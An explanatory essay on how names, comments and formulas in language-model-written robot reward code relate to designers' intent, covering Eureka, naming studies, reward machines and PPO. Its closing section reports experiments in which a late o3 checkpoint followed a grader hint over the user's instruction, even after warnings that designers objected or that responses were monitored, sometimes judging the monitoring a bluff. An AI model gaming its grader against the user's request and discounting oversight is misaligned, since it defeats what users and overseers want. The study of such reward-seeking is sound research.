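A reward function's structure is even less informative than that of a ClassEval program. Reward functions for robots mostly consist of distances, exponentials and weighted sums, whatever the task. A Minesweeper class contains rules that few other programs share, but the formula that rewards a gripper for approaching a handle would work just as well for a hand approaching a cup. So removing names should reduce the readability of a reward function more than that of a competition program, and possibly more than that of a ClassEval program. Formulas that compare orientations are an exception, since a reader can at least tell from them that something has to turn.

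Reward code is usually short, so a reader can follow all the arithmetic even without names. The reader also tends to know that it is a reward function and that higher values are therefore meant to be better. Someone who didn't know this might mistake `f0` for a cost to minimise.

In ordinary code, the function's name tends to be the most useful name for a summary. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the summaries' average score was 16.8 after replacing a function's name, 18.5 after replacing an input's name and 19.0 after replacing another variable's name. In Eureka's programs, the function is called `compute_reward` for most tasks, so its name rarely helps distinguish one task from another.

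Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a similar effect in decompiled code, which is source-like text that a tool reconstructs from a finished program. They trained a small language model to summarise such code, and it scored 58.8 with all the remaining names, 47.0 without the function name and 44.2 without any names. But decompiling had already destroyed most of the variable names, so the model had few names to use besides the function's. In Eureka's programs, the function name `compute_reward` doesn't identify the task, so a reader has to rely more on the variable names.

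Losing those names may be particularly harmful in Python, the language that Eureka and Text2Reward use. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) found that removing a single kind of name lowered models' performance more on Python than on Java. The paper attributes this to Java's wordier style, which leaves other clues in place.

### Components under any label

Separate components are informative even without meaningful labels. Suppose the drawer is open to 0.2 and the total reward is 56.1. Many combinations of terms could produce that total. If a log lists the components as `c1` = 1.0, `c2` = 0.5 and `c3` = 54.6, a reader can see that `c3` accounts for nearly all of it.

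However, a log of components doesn't show how the program combines them. In one of GPT-4's programs for turning an object in a simulated hand, the total reward is a rotation term multiplied by a distance term, minus a penalty. A high value for one term therefore adds little to the total when the other is close to zero. A reader who assumed that the components were added together would miss this unless they read the formula.

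Whoever writes the reward code also chooses how to divide it into components. GPT-4 gave the drawer program two terms for getting close to the handle, one for the gripper as a whole and one for its fingers. Another programmer might have written a single term that produced the same values. The number of components is therefore weak evidence of how many separate things the designers cared about.

Designers can deliberately make the division into components more informative. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a system in which a programmer first specifies the reward for the task. A language model then writes an additional reward for one user's preferences, using a prompt that, much like Eureka's, asks for the total and a dictionary of components. Because the preferences are in their own function, a reader can tell which terms define the task and which reflect how this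 user wants it done. Weights and names rarely show this difference when all the terms are in one sum.

### What the comments add

GPT-4 put seven comments in the drawer program, but they add almost no information for the reader because each just describes the code below it. For example, the comment above the calculation of the total is "Compute the total reward".

The comments in Eureka's program for a block-pushing task are a little more useful. According to one, the hands should be close to the block "for better control", so the reader learns that closeness is a means of pushing it. The reader couldn't learn this from the variable names in that line, such as `left_hand_reward`.

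The human-written reward for the same task contains several old formulas that somebody commented out, including one that measured how far the object had turned from its target orientation. Ma and colleagues describe this program as difficult to parse and see the leftovers as a sign of trial and error. The leftovers may still interest a reader looking for the designer's purpose, because they record an idea that the working code no longer contains. But they don't show why the designer dropped it. The designer may not have cared about orientation, or may have found that the term made training harder. The comment above the formula refers to a "cube in hand", which suggests that somebody copied the code from another task, so the idea may not even belong to this one.

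The renaming experiments are little help in judging the value of comments. Le and colleagues focused on names because many programs have no comments. If a reward program has good names, its comments are probably most useful where they give a reason, but most of GPT-4's comments don't give one.

### Shared words with different numbers

Two reward functions can have the same aim and very similar names and still disagree about which moments deserve a high reward. The correlations between Eureka's rewards and the human experts' measure this disagreement. Ma and colleagues calculated them to find out whether GPT-4 was only rewriting familiar rewards in different words. If E and H are Eureka's reward and the expert's for the same training steps, the Pearson correlation is

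$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(E, H)}{\sigma_E\, \sigma_H}$$

The numerator, the covariance, is positive if the two rewards tend to be high at the same steps. Dividing by the standard deviations σ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Adding a constant to either reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the choice of units can't cause a low correlation.

A few of the correlations were negative, including the −0.30 for the drawer program. The program's wording doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Ma and colleagues modelled the reward terms for L2R, the older template system, on the human rewards where they could. For the drawer task, those terms were the distance from the hand and the extension of the drawer, which are also the main quantities in GPT-4's program.

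The shape of the formulas is one likely cause. L2R's drawer term changes by the same amount for each centimetre, while GPT-4's grows exponentially. Compare GPT-4's program with an invented reward that equals the drawer's opening minus the gripper's distance from the handle:

| Moment | GPT-4's program | Invented reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper on the handle, drawer shut | about 2.4 | 0 |
| Drawer open to 0.39, gripper 0.5 away | about 2,440 | −0.11 |

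Both functions reward an open drawer and a nearby gripper, and both could use the same variable names. But they rank the two moments in opposite orders, so their correlation across those moments is −1.

Another published reward for the same robot and task shows that designers with the same goal may choose very different numbers and priorities. In MotrixLab's *Franka Open Cabinet*, the term for opening the drawer is also exponential, 20 × (exp(opening) − 1), which gives about 9.5 at an opening of 0.39. Closing the fingers too far from the handle brings a penalty of 20, more than twice as much. The program also cancels the opening reward if the drawer is open while the gripper is more than three centimetres from the handle, to stop the robot from forcing the drawer open some other way. GPT-4's program has no such rule. MotrixLab's reward is not the human reward in Ma and colleagues' comparison,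 so it can't explain the −0.30.

Two terms can always agree on which of two openings is better and still not correlate perfectly. For example, GPT-4's opening term and MotrixLab's have a correlation of 0.81 at openings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.39, because GPT-4's rises so sharply at the end. The correlation also depends on which steps go into the calculation. Ma and colleagues used steps from policies that were learning from Eureka's rewards, and policies learning from the human rewards would have encountered different situations.

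Ma and colleagues take the negative correlations as evidence that GPT-4 can discover principles of reward design that go against human intuition. They may be right about how to teach a task, but the correlations are weak evidence of whether GPT-4 and the experts wanted different outcomes. As the shaping theorem shows, two rewards can differ at nearly every step and still have the same best policy. For the drawer task, the names are more useful than the formulas for seeing what the two designers had in common, but less useful for seeing how they differed.

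### What each form exposes

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes the names from reward functions and measures how well people or language models can then identify the task. The closest work is probably GRACE, whose reward program for the one-legged robot labels its inputs "feature 5" and so on instead of giving them descriptive names. But Sapora and colleagues tested whether such programs could train a policy, not whether a reader could tell what they were for.

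A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give readers Eureka's programs, whose task sentences are public, with and without names and comments. Readers would need to state each program's purpose in their own words as well as choose from a list of tasks, since the Face/Off results suggest that the two methods could give very different answers. The test would also need some unpublished tasks, so that a model used as a reader couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

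Until someone runs such a test, any comparison has to rely on reading individual programs and on the studies of ordinary code. The table below makes that comparison for rewards like the drawer program. The first column is for a reader who sees only the total reward for the steps a robot took.

| Part of the purpose | Numbers only | Anonymised code | Named code | Named code with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
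| Immediate goal | Some moments are much better than others | One unknown quantity should grow | Open the drawer | Open the drawer |
| Sub-goals | Mixed into the total | Three points should approach a fourth | Reach the handle and close the fingers around it | The same, sometimes with a reason why a step helps |
| Relative priorities | Only a rough impression, from the steps taken | Exact, from the formula | Exact, and attached to things in the world | The same, sometimes with notes on tuning |
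| Side constraints, if the code has any | Visible only if the robot broke them | A penalty on an unknown quantity | A penalty on a named quantity | Sometimes a reason for the penalty |
| Success mark, if only the fitness function has it | Missing | Missing | Missing | Usually missing |
| Reason for wanting the task done | Missing | Missing | Missing | Rarely present |

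## What if the words and the arithmetic disagree?

Names and comments are often the clearest clue to what a reward program is for, but nothing ensures that they match the arithmetic. Eureka scores programs only by the policies they produce, so a mislabelled term can remain through every round of the search. Several of the programs that Ma and colleagues print contain terms that do something quite different from what their names suggest.

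### A speed penalty that spares the fastest spins

To illustrate how Eureka edits a reward, Ma and colleagues annotate a program for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. One of GPT-4's additions is a component called `angular_velocity_penalty`. Angular velocity is the speed of rotation, so a reader would expect a larger deduction for a faster spin. If ω is the speed, the program deducts this amount whenever ω is above 0.5:

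$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

The minus sign in the exponent makes the deduction shrink as the speed rises:

| Speed of rotation | Amount deducted |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 |
| 3.0 | less than 0.000001 |

A policy can avoid nearly all of the penalty by turning the object slowly or by spinning it very fast.

GPT-4 probably reused a formula that works well for rewards. An expression like e^(−10d) is a common way to reward closeness because it is highest when the distance d is zero. GPT-4 uses it for the fingertips in the same program. Subtracting the same kind of expression creates a penalty that shrinks toward zero as the excess speed grows. If GPT-4 had subtracted 0.2 × (1 − e^(−5(ω − 0.5))) instead, the penalty would have grown with speed.

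The same mistake appears in the search where GPT-4 added a penalty on fast rotation to make the spinning more stable. GPT-4 describes it as a penalty for "large angular velocities", but it falls from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.00005 at a speed of 6. Even so, the new program scored higher than the previous one. The high penalties just above 5 may have kept a slowly turning hand from speeding up, or the penalty may have done nothing useful. The higher score could also be luck, because Eureka trains only one policy on each program during the search.

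Eureka's automatic feedback is unlikely to expose this kind of error, because it shows how a reward component changes during training, not with speed. A penalty close to zero looks like success whether the hand is turning the object gently or spinning it too fast for the penalty to register.

### Distances and orientations

An earlier version of the annotated program has a component called `distance_reward`, which is the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip. The program adds it to the total, so the reward rises as the fingers move away. GPT-4 later replaced it with e^(−10d), which falls from 0.61 to 0.007 as the distance grows from 0.05 to 0.5. Ma and colleagues label this edit as a change of functional form, but it also reversed the incentive. The name stayed the same and fits both versions, since a "distance reward" could be a reward for distance or a reward calculated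 from it.

The component for orientation has a subtler problem. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and every orientation has two of them, q and −q. A program that compares orientations should treat the two as identical. GPT-4's program multiplies the matching numbers of the object's and the goal's quaternions and adds up the results, which gives a value d between −1 and 1. It then computes

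$$e^{-30\,|d - 1|/2}$$

An object in exactly the right orientation therefore earns either 1 or almost nothing, depending on which of the two quaternions the simulator uses. The program can measure an object a quarter turn from its goal as three quarters of a turn away, and then it rewards the hand for turning the object the long way round. How often this happens depends on how the simulator chooses signs. The human-written reward for another Eureka task, catching a thrown object, uses a formula that gives the same result for q and −q.

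A different program for the same hand contains a comment that is plainly false. GPT-4 replaces d with the smaller of d and 1 − d, and the comment describes this as making sure that the value "is in the range [0, 1]". The actual range is −1 to 0.5. The two programs then reward very different things:

| d | Object's angle from the goal | Annotated program | Program with the false comment |
|---|---|---|---|
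| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 90° | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 180° | almost 0 | 1 |
| −0.71 | 90° | almost 0 | 1.42 |
| −1 | 0° | almost 0 | 1.65 |

The second program gives its highest reward for the correct orientation only when the two quaternions have opposite signs. When the signs match, the correct orientation earns no more than one that is half a turn off. The program still beat the expert's reward, with a normalised score of 1.45. Both programs give their rotation terms sensible names, so a reader who relied on the names would assume the terms do the same job.

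Some labels describe variables that the reward calculation never uses. Eureka requires a named temperature variable. GPT-4's first program for the hand includes one called `rotation_temp`, sets it to 20, and describes it in a comment as the scaling factor for the rotation reward. But the formula contains the number 20 instead of the variable, so changing `rotation_temp` has no effect.

### Explanations that get the edit wrong

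GPT-4's prose can be wrong about its own edits. In the catching task, the human-written reward was

$$e^{-10\,\text{distance} \,-\, 0.2\,\text{angle}}$$

The training report showed that the angle was hardly improving. GPT-4 announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component as it was. Its new program works out to

$$e^{-12.5\,\text{distance} \,-\, 0.1\,\text{angle}}$$

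GPT-4 halved the weight on the angle and increased the weight on distance. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%. Anyone who read only the explanation would credit the improvement to a stronger rotation reward, even though it had become weaker.

A similar mismatch appears in the reward code for the humanoid that learned to run from a person's typed feedback. In response to the complaint about squat jumps, GPT-4 wrote a term with the comment "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)". The term counts zeros in columns 54 and 55 of the robot's measurements. According to the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this humanoid, those columns contain forces at two joints, and the foot sensor readings are in columns 75 to 86. The term also adds up the zeros across all the robots training in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty no matter which one jumped.

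The person giving feedback noticed when GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso, but never objected to the jumping term. Its wrong columns are harder to spot, because finding them requires counting through the list of measurements, whereas reading the comments is enough to notice a missing penalty.

### Costs with the name "reward"

The kettle task has the opposite problem: its arithmetic is sound, but its names are misleading. A pair of robot hands has to pick up a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. The human-written program adds up the distances from the right hand's fingertips to the kettle's handle and stores the result as `right_hand_dist_rew`. It does the same for the left hand and the bucket. It then subtracts both totals, so the values named as rewards act as penalties.

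The labels make the training log easy to misread. `right_hand_dist_reward` falls from 0.93 to 0.42 during training, which means that the fingers have moved closer to the kettle, though a falling reward looks like failure. Another component, `up_reward`, depends on the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle, not on height.

When GPT-4 revised the program, it kept all of these names and still subtracted the two hand terms. It had evidently followed the formula as well as the labels, since a programmer who trusted the labels would have added those terms. It also fixed an incentive that isn't apparent from the names. In the human version, once both hands are in position, `up_reward` is 0.5 minus twice the distance from spout to bucket. At a distance of 0.4 this is −0.3, so the robot would score better on this term by keeping its hands out of position, where the term is zero.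 In GPT-4's version, the weighted term is 1 at the same distance. This may be a large part of why policies trained on GPT-4's version succeeded so much more often.

### The aim and the incentive

A reward term's name can describe its purpose correctly while its formula rewards the wrong behaviour. The name `angular_velocity_penalty` is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote the term to discourage fast spinning, even though the formula barely does so. A reader needs both the name and the formula to see the mistake. Someone who trusts the name would understand the aim but misjudge the incentive. If the names were anonymised, a careful reader would work out the incentive but might conclude that somebody wanted to discourage moderate speeds and not high ones.

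The arithmetic is a better guide than the words to what training will encourage, but the words usually tell a reader more about what the author meant. They can mislead about that too, as `up_reward` does. The author may also be the language model alone, as with the speed penalty.

In inverse reward design, the observer has to allow for the designer's mistakes without any direct sign of where they are. A name that contradicts its formula is a direct sign of a mistake, and it can be easy to find. For the speed penalty, evaluating the formula at three or four speeds is enough to show the contradiction.

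### Do language models follow false names?

A language model that reads reward code might rely on the names and never check the formulas. Shen and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this problem with their renaming method, Face/Off. In the misleading condition, each program gets its names from an unrelated program, the donor. Models then had to choose between the correct description of the code and the donor's description. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give about 50%:

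| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The three models that had done well with placeholders chose the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time when the names were false. The code still contained everything needed to answer correctly, so the false names must have outweighed it.

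Summaries of misleadingly named programs were also closer to the donor's description than to a random one, though closest to the correct one. In code search, OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 47.2 with false names, compared with 72.2 with placeholders.

A language model can follow misleading names even when the arithmetic contradicts them. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the start of a function that computes the average distance of some numbers from their mean. The first line calculates the mean by dividing the sum of the numbers by how many there are. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. But when the function was called `even_odd_count` and the mean was called `even_count`, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers and returns the difference.

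False names had much less effect when nearby code determined the answer. On the task of identifying a variable's type, misleading names made no statistically significant difference compared with the original ones. Whether a penalty grows or shrinks with speed also depends on only a few lines, so a model might do well if asked that specific question, but it would have less reason to check those lines if asked to summarise the whole program.

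Shen and colleagues also tried to make the models rely less on names. One method was to show the models renamed examples with correct answers. Another was to tell them that the names might have been altered and have them replace the names with placeholders before answering. They also combined the two methods. This improved several of the scores for misleadingly named code, but never raised them to the scores for the original code.

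Three smaller models were trained further on anonymised programs. On a measure of word overlap, CodeT5's summaries of misleadingly named code improved from 11.7 to 15.0, while its summaries of normally named code fell from 22.6 to 20.9. The gap therefore shrank by nearly half, partly because of the lower score for normally named code. Training on an equal mix of original and anonymised programs avoided that loss but raised the score for misleadingly named code only to 12.3.

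Face/Off's false names are much more misleading than the names in Eureka's programs, which usually describe the right aim. A model that relied heavily on Eureka's names would therefore tend to report the purpose correctly but miss the errors in the formulas.

### What goes wrong most often

The mistakes in Eureka's printed programs don't show how common such mistakes are. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give some frequencies for a different system. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for nine grid-world puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, and for four simulated robots. If a reward did poorly in a short training run, the system returned the code to Haiku with the results and a likely diagnosis. The researchers later sampled 49 of the functions that had gone through this process and labelled the main fault in each:

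| Main fault | Functions |
|---|---|
| Reward flooding, in which repeated small rewards drown out the goal | 23 |
| Misunderstanding of the environment or its programming interface | 17 |
| Other, mixed or unclear, including one reward that was too weak | 9 |

Misunderstandings were the main problem in the grid worlds, and flooding in the robot tasks. All of these functions had already been sent back for revision, so the counts don't show how often Haiku's rewards fail overall.

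Misunderstandings are the faults most likely to make the words and the arithmetic disagree. In the grid worlds, action 0 means "turn left", but Haiku sometimes treated the action numbers as directions of travel. It also referred to data fields that didn't exist. The humanoid's jumping penalty contains a similar mistake. Its comment is clear, but the code uses the wrong column numbers.

With flooding, every word in the program can be accurate. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward in a locked-door puzzle, and the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key and a one-time reward of 0.25 for opening the door, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. A comment describing either per-step reward as a small bonus would be true, but a reader could still miss the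 problem because it comes from repetition.

That may be why flooding was harder to label. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same 49 functions independently, and its labels matched theirs on 35. It found all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding.

Better documentation seems to prevent the most obvious misunderstandings. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues gave three models a complete description of the interface and a short list of mistakes to avoid. An automated check of the first and final programs found no invented data fields and no invalid action numbers. But such a check can't detect a valid number used for the wrong action.

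Describing the common failures also helped Haiku repair its rewards. On a puzzle called KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when Haiku revised its rewards using only the training results. The success rate was 70.7% when Haiku also had a general list of common failures, and 86.7% when it had a specific diagnosis as well. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit may have come from the general list.

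A wrong diagnosis could mislead Haiku, though. The system displayed the warning "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" when rewards were high and the success rate was low. Two robot tasks, which involved running or hopping forward, had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether the total reward was rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms, but the robots' performance did not reliably improve.

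## Does the policy trained on the reward learn any of what the code says?

The policy never receives the names in the reward code as input, because the code affects it only through numbers. GPT-4, which wrote the code, gets the names back every time Eureka prompts it for a revision.

### From the program to the weights

In Eureka's cabinet task, the policy takes in 23 measurements and outputs 9 numbers that control the robot. After each step, the reward program returns a total and a dictionary of components. The total goes to PPO, the training algorithm, and the dictionary goes only into the report to GPT-4.

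PPO compares what each action led to with what a second network had predicted. If an action led to a return of 12 and the prediction was 10, the action's advantage A is 2. Leaving out some refinements, PPO changes the policy's weights θ (the values inside the network that determine its output) in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy picks action a_t when its measurements are s_t. The gradient ∇ is the change in weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The reward program affects this sum only through the advantages, which PPO calculates from the totals.

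The names and comments in the cabinet program make no difference to the policy. Suppose we replace the program with its anonymised version, `f0`, and train again with the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a run. Both runs start with identical weights and measurements, so they take the same first action, and both programs return the same reward for it. Identical rewards produce identical updates, so the weights in the two runs match until training ends.

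On real hardware, the match may not be exact. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the library that Eureka's reward programs use, identical seeds don't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. But two runs of the original program can differ for the same reasons, so the names don't cause these differences.

Names can affect later policies indirectly. If somebody relabelled a component in the report, GPT-4 might interpret the results differently and write a different reward program for the next round. The next policy would then train on different reward values, though it still wouldn't receive the label.

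### What gets through without words

The policy can learn whatever behavior consistently earns high reward. In the cabinet task, pulling the drawer leads to high returns, so PPO trains the policy to pull more often. If a name in the code and its formula disagree, as with the speed penalty that doesn't penalize fast spins, only the formula affects the policy.

The policy also depends on when episodes end. One of GPT-4's humanoid programs rewards only speed and torso height. By the end of training, the policy earned an average reward of about 207 per step. The simulator normally ends an episode when the humanoid's torso drops too low, so a fall that ended an episode ten steps early would lose the policy about 2,000 in reward. This gave the policy a strong incentive to stay up, although no term in the program refers to falling.

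The choice of observations can give the policy part of the purpose more directly. The humanoid's task sentence specifies running as fast as possible but gives no direction. The fitness function, however, measures progress towards a target, and the tenth of the policy's 108 measurements is the angle to that target. An engineer chose to include that angle. The policy receives the number without a label, and would probably learn just as well if the engineer had listed the measurements in a different order.

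In the pen-spinning task, Ma and colleagues give the policy a target orientation as one of its inputs. When the pen reaches that orientation, the simulator supplies the next one. The spinning pattern is a sequence of these targets, so the policy can perform the whole trick while receiving only one target at a time.

### Using a pattern without representing a designer

A trained policy may internally represent how far open the drawer is, because this helps it choose actions. It is much harder to see why the policy would represent the person who wanted the drawer open.

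If two designers want a drawer open for different reasons but write the same reward and use the same simulator and seed, their training runs will be identical. The finished policy therefore cannot depend on their reasons.

The policy also has no use for a representation of its designer if the designer's wishes are the same in every episode, because information that never changes can't help it decide when to pull and when to let go. The pen's target orientation, by contrast, changes during training, and the policy has to use it to earn a high reward. If the policy worked for several people with different wishes, and its measurements contained clues about who was present, it might well learn to tell them apart. Even then, it could use a rule such as "pull harder when measurement 12 is high", which doesn't require any concept of a person with wishes.

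### Giving the agent the structure of its reward

In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues question why researchers hide the reward function from the agent. They find it reasonable to assume that the agent doesn't know how its environment will respond to its actions, but they see less reason to hide the reward function, since somebody had to program it. They propose showing the agent the reward function's code in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

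That form is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. It has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀ and possibly some final states. A separate labelling function L detects events in the environment, such as reaching the coffee machine. In the simplest version, two rules use the current state u and the set of detected events σ:

$$u' = \delta_u(u, \sigma), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, \sigma)$$

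The first rule gives the next state and the second gives the reward.

In their main example, an agent on a grid has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration ends it with nothing. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a short successful route:

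| Move | Position afterwards | Event | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – |
| Left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | office | finished | 1 |

The agent visits (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time and down the second, so a policy that takes only the agent's position as input can't reliably choose the right move. Adding the reward machine's state to the input solves this.

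### Learning from what would have happened

The learning algorithm can also use the rules to learn more from each step. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. It receives no reward, and an ordinary algorithm learns only that this step doesn't get it coffee. An algorithm that uses the rules can also look up the reward for the same step in u₁, which is 1, so it can learn how to reach the office before the agent has ever found the coffee.

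Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. After an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the algorithm generates one experience for every state ū of the reward machine:

$$\{\langle s, \bar{u}, a, \delta_r(\bar{u}, \sigma), s', \delta_u(\bar{u}, \sigma)\rangle : \bar{u} \in U\}, \qquad \sigma = L(s, a, s')$$

These experiences are accurate because the step from (4, 5) to (4, 4) is the same with or without coffee. In small grid worlds, where the algorithm can store a separate estimate for each situation, it still provably converges to the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every situation. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. PPO normally can't, so Eureka's training setup couldn't adopt the method without changes.

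The clearest gains were in tasks with a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah. In one task, it had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using large forces. With counterfactual experience, the robot averaged about 9 laps by the end of learning. Without counterfactual experience, the same learning algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, over three days of computation. That version received the reward machine's state as an input, so knowing the current stage of the task wasn't enough to learn it.

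A second method, which trains a separate small policy for each transition between stages, averaged about 6 laps. Each policy is trained to finish its own stage as fast as possible, so the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it before turning around. The agent that learned from counterfactual experience slowed down before the turn.

The order reversed on a task with a single reward at the end of a chain of checkpoints. The small policies got the robot to the last checkpoint in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience helped only in some runs, because imagining a different stage rarely revealed any additional reward. The runs where it helped took about 120 steps.

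Extra experiences can require much more computation. On ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid world, they raised the average running time from 1.3 minutes to 49.2. On the lap task, the running time was 6.4 hours with them, compared with 7.7 for the ordinary algorithm.

*About Time* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks with time limits. In its taxi task, a taxi has to pick up a passenger, visit a given location and reach the destination while meeting several timing constraints. Counterfactual experiences with different timings led to higher returns and shorter episodes.

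### Symbols that need no meaning

A reward machine gives an agent the order of the sub-goals, the alternatives and the events that end an attempt, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from thousands of rewards. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) also argue for sharing the structure that designers already know. They add counters to the reward machine, so that a task can require the agent to visit A some number of times, then B, and then C as many times as it visited A. An ordinary reward machine can't express that rule when the number of visits has no limit.

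But the renaming argument still applies. If "coffee" became `e1` and "office" became `e2` throughout, the learning algorithm would perform the same calculations. It can use the rule that `e1` must come before `e2` without information about what coffee is or why someone in an office might want it. Likewise, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward, whether the designers value the decorations or think the agent might trip.

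Giving an agent the complete rules also doesn't protect it from a badly chosen reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that designers may forget to penalise a side effect, and that reward machines in general don't solve this problem.

Agents can learn some of the structure for themselves. Parac and colleagues' system infers a reward machine from experience, even when its event detectors make mistakes. It did about as well as systems with handmade reward machines and better than a recurrent network, which has a memory but must learn what to remember. People still chose which events the system detects. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) presents a system that infers hidden stages in how an environment behaves, but someone who knows the domain has to supply two events that reveal the current stage. In a medical example, one of these events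 is a spontaneous recovery, which can happen only after the hidden change. The choice of events is evidence of what the designers thought mattered, but the agent is given that choice and doesn't learn it.

### When words reach the policy

Researchers can also deliberately give the policy words as input. In *ARM-FM*, by Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), a language model writes a reward machine, along with the code that detects its events and a short instruction for each state, such as "Pick up a blue key". Another model converts the current instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the policy receives that list along with its observations. Changing "blue key" to "item 7" would therefore change the policy's input and its training.

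In one experiment, a single policy learned up to ten grid-world tasks at once. It learned little when it had the embeddings but not the reward machine's rewards, and its performance dropped quickly as the number of tasks grew. With the rewards but no embeddings, it could learn several tasks but struggled because it had no information about which sub-goal was active. It maintained high performance on all ten only when it had both.

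A policy trained on two tasks also solved a third that combined familiar sub-goals, without further training. This doesn't show how much the policy learned from the wording, because it might also have solved the third task if each familiar sub-goal had been given a fixed code number instead. Embeddings should help most with new instructions, since the embedding of "pick up a red key" is close to that of "pick up a blue key". The two are close because of how people use the words, and the policy learns from rewards how to act on that similarity. The instructions describe only what to do next, not why.

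The policy can also be a language model that has learned from human text and is then trained with reinforcement learning. Renaming the reward program's variables still doesn't change training if the program isn't in the model's input. But the argument about designers is much weaker here. The cabinet policy would have to develop a representation of a designer from nothing, with no reward for doing so, whereas a language model has already read a great deal about programmers, tests and people who give instructions. Training could strengthen a connection between what earns reward and what the model has learned about such people.

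The rewards alone wouldn't determine which connection formed. If a programming task rewards answers that pass a set of tests, a model might learn to do what the user wants or to satisfy whoever wrote the tests. Both earn the same reward as long as the tests are good. The model's prompts also describe its tasks in words, so its observations can contain far more of the designers' purpose than 23 measurements of a robot and a cabinet. If the prompts include the reward program, the model also observes the names and comments in the code, and changing a name or comment could change what the model learns.

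## What does a language model gain from reading how it is scored?

A language model can read about how it is scored in its prompt, in files it can open while it works, or in its training documents. A model that reads such text can learn what earns a high score before earning one, which Eureka's robot policies could not do. It is harder to establish whether the model also learns what the designers wanted. Most experiments so far measure how models behave after reading about a grader, and the text is usually plain English, with very little reward code.

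### Scoring text in the prompt

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, give a small example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). A user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy saved near the end of a stage of training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

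The block gave the model a rule that it could not have guessed from the request, but no reason why anyone would reward even numbers. The model also got no reward for following the rule, because this was an evaluation and not training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same o3 training run, varies this set-up. The hint favors odd numbers, and the "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint instead of the direct instruction. The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than both an early checkpoint and the released o3, which had also gone through safety training.

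Whether the model followed a hint depended on the hint's label. It followed hints about a "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but it did not follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss". So it used the label to work out whether a high value was good or bad, rather than simply producing whatever number the block mentioned. A reader of the anonymous drawer program `f0` has to get that information from somewhere else. The late checkpoint could even use a hint written in an obscure and notoriously hard-to-read programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone.

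Other versions of the prompt included part of the designers' purpose. Some explained that following the hint would be misaligned, and some added, with growing emphasis, that the designers did not want it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It also did so when the prompt warned that somebody would check nearly every response, or that a human would review the model's reasoning after any violation. In some of these cases, the model decided that the threat was a bluff.

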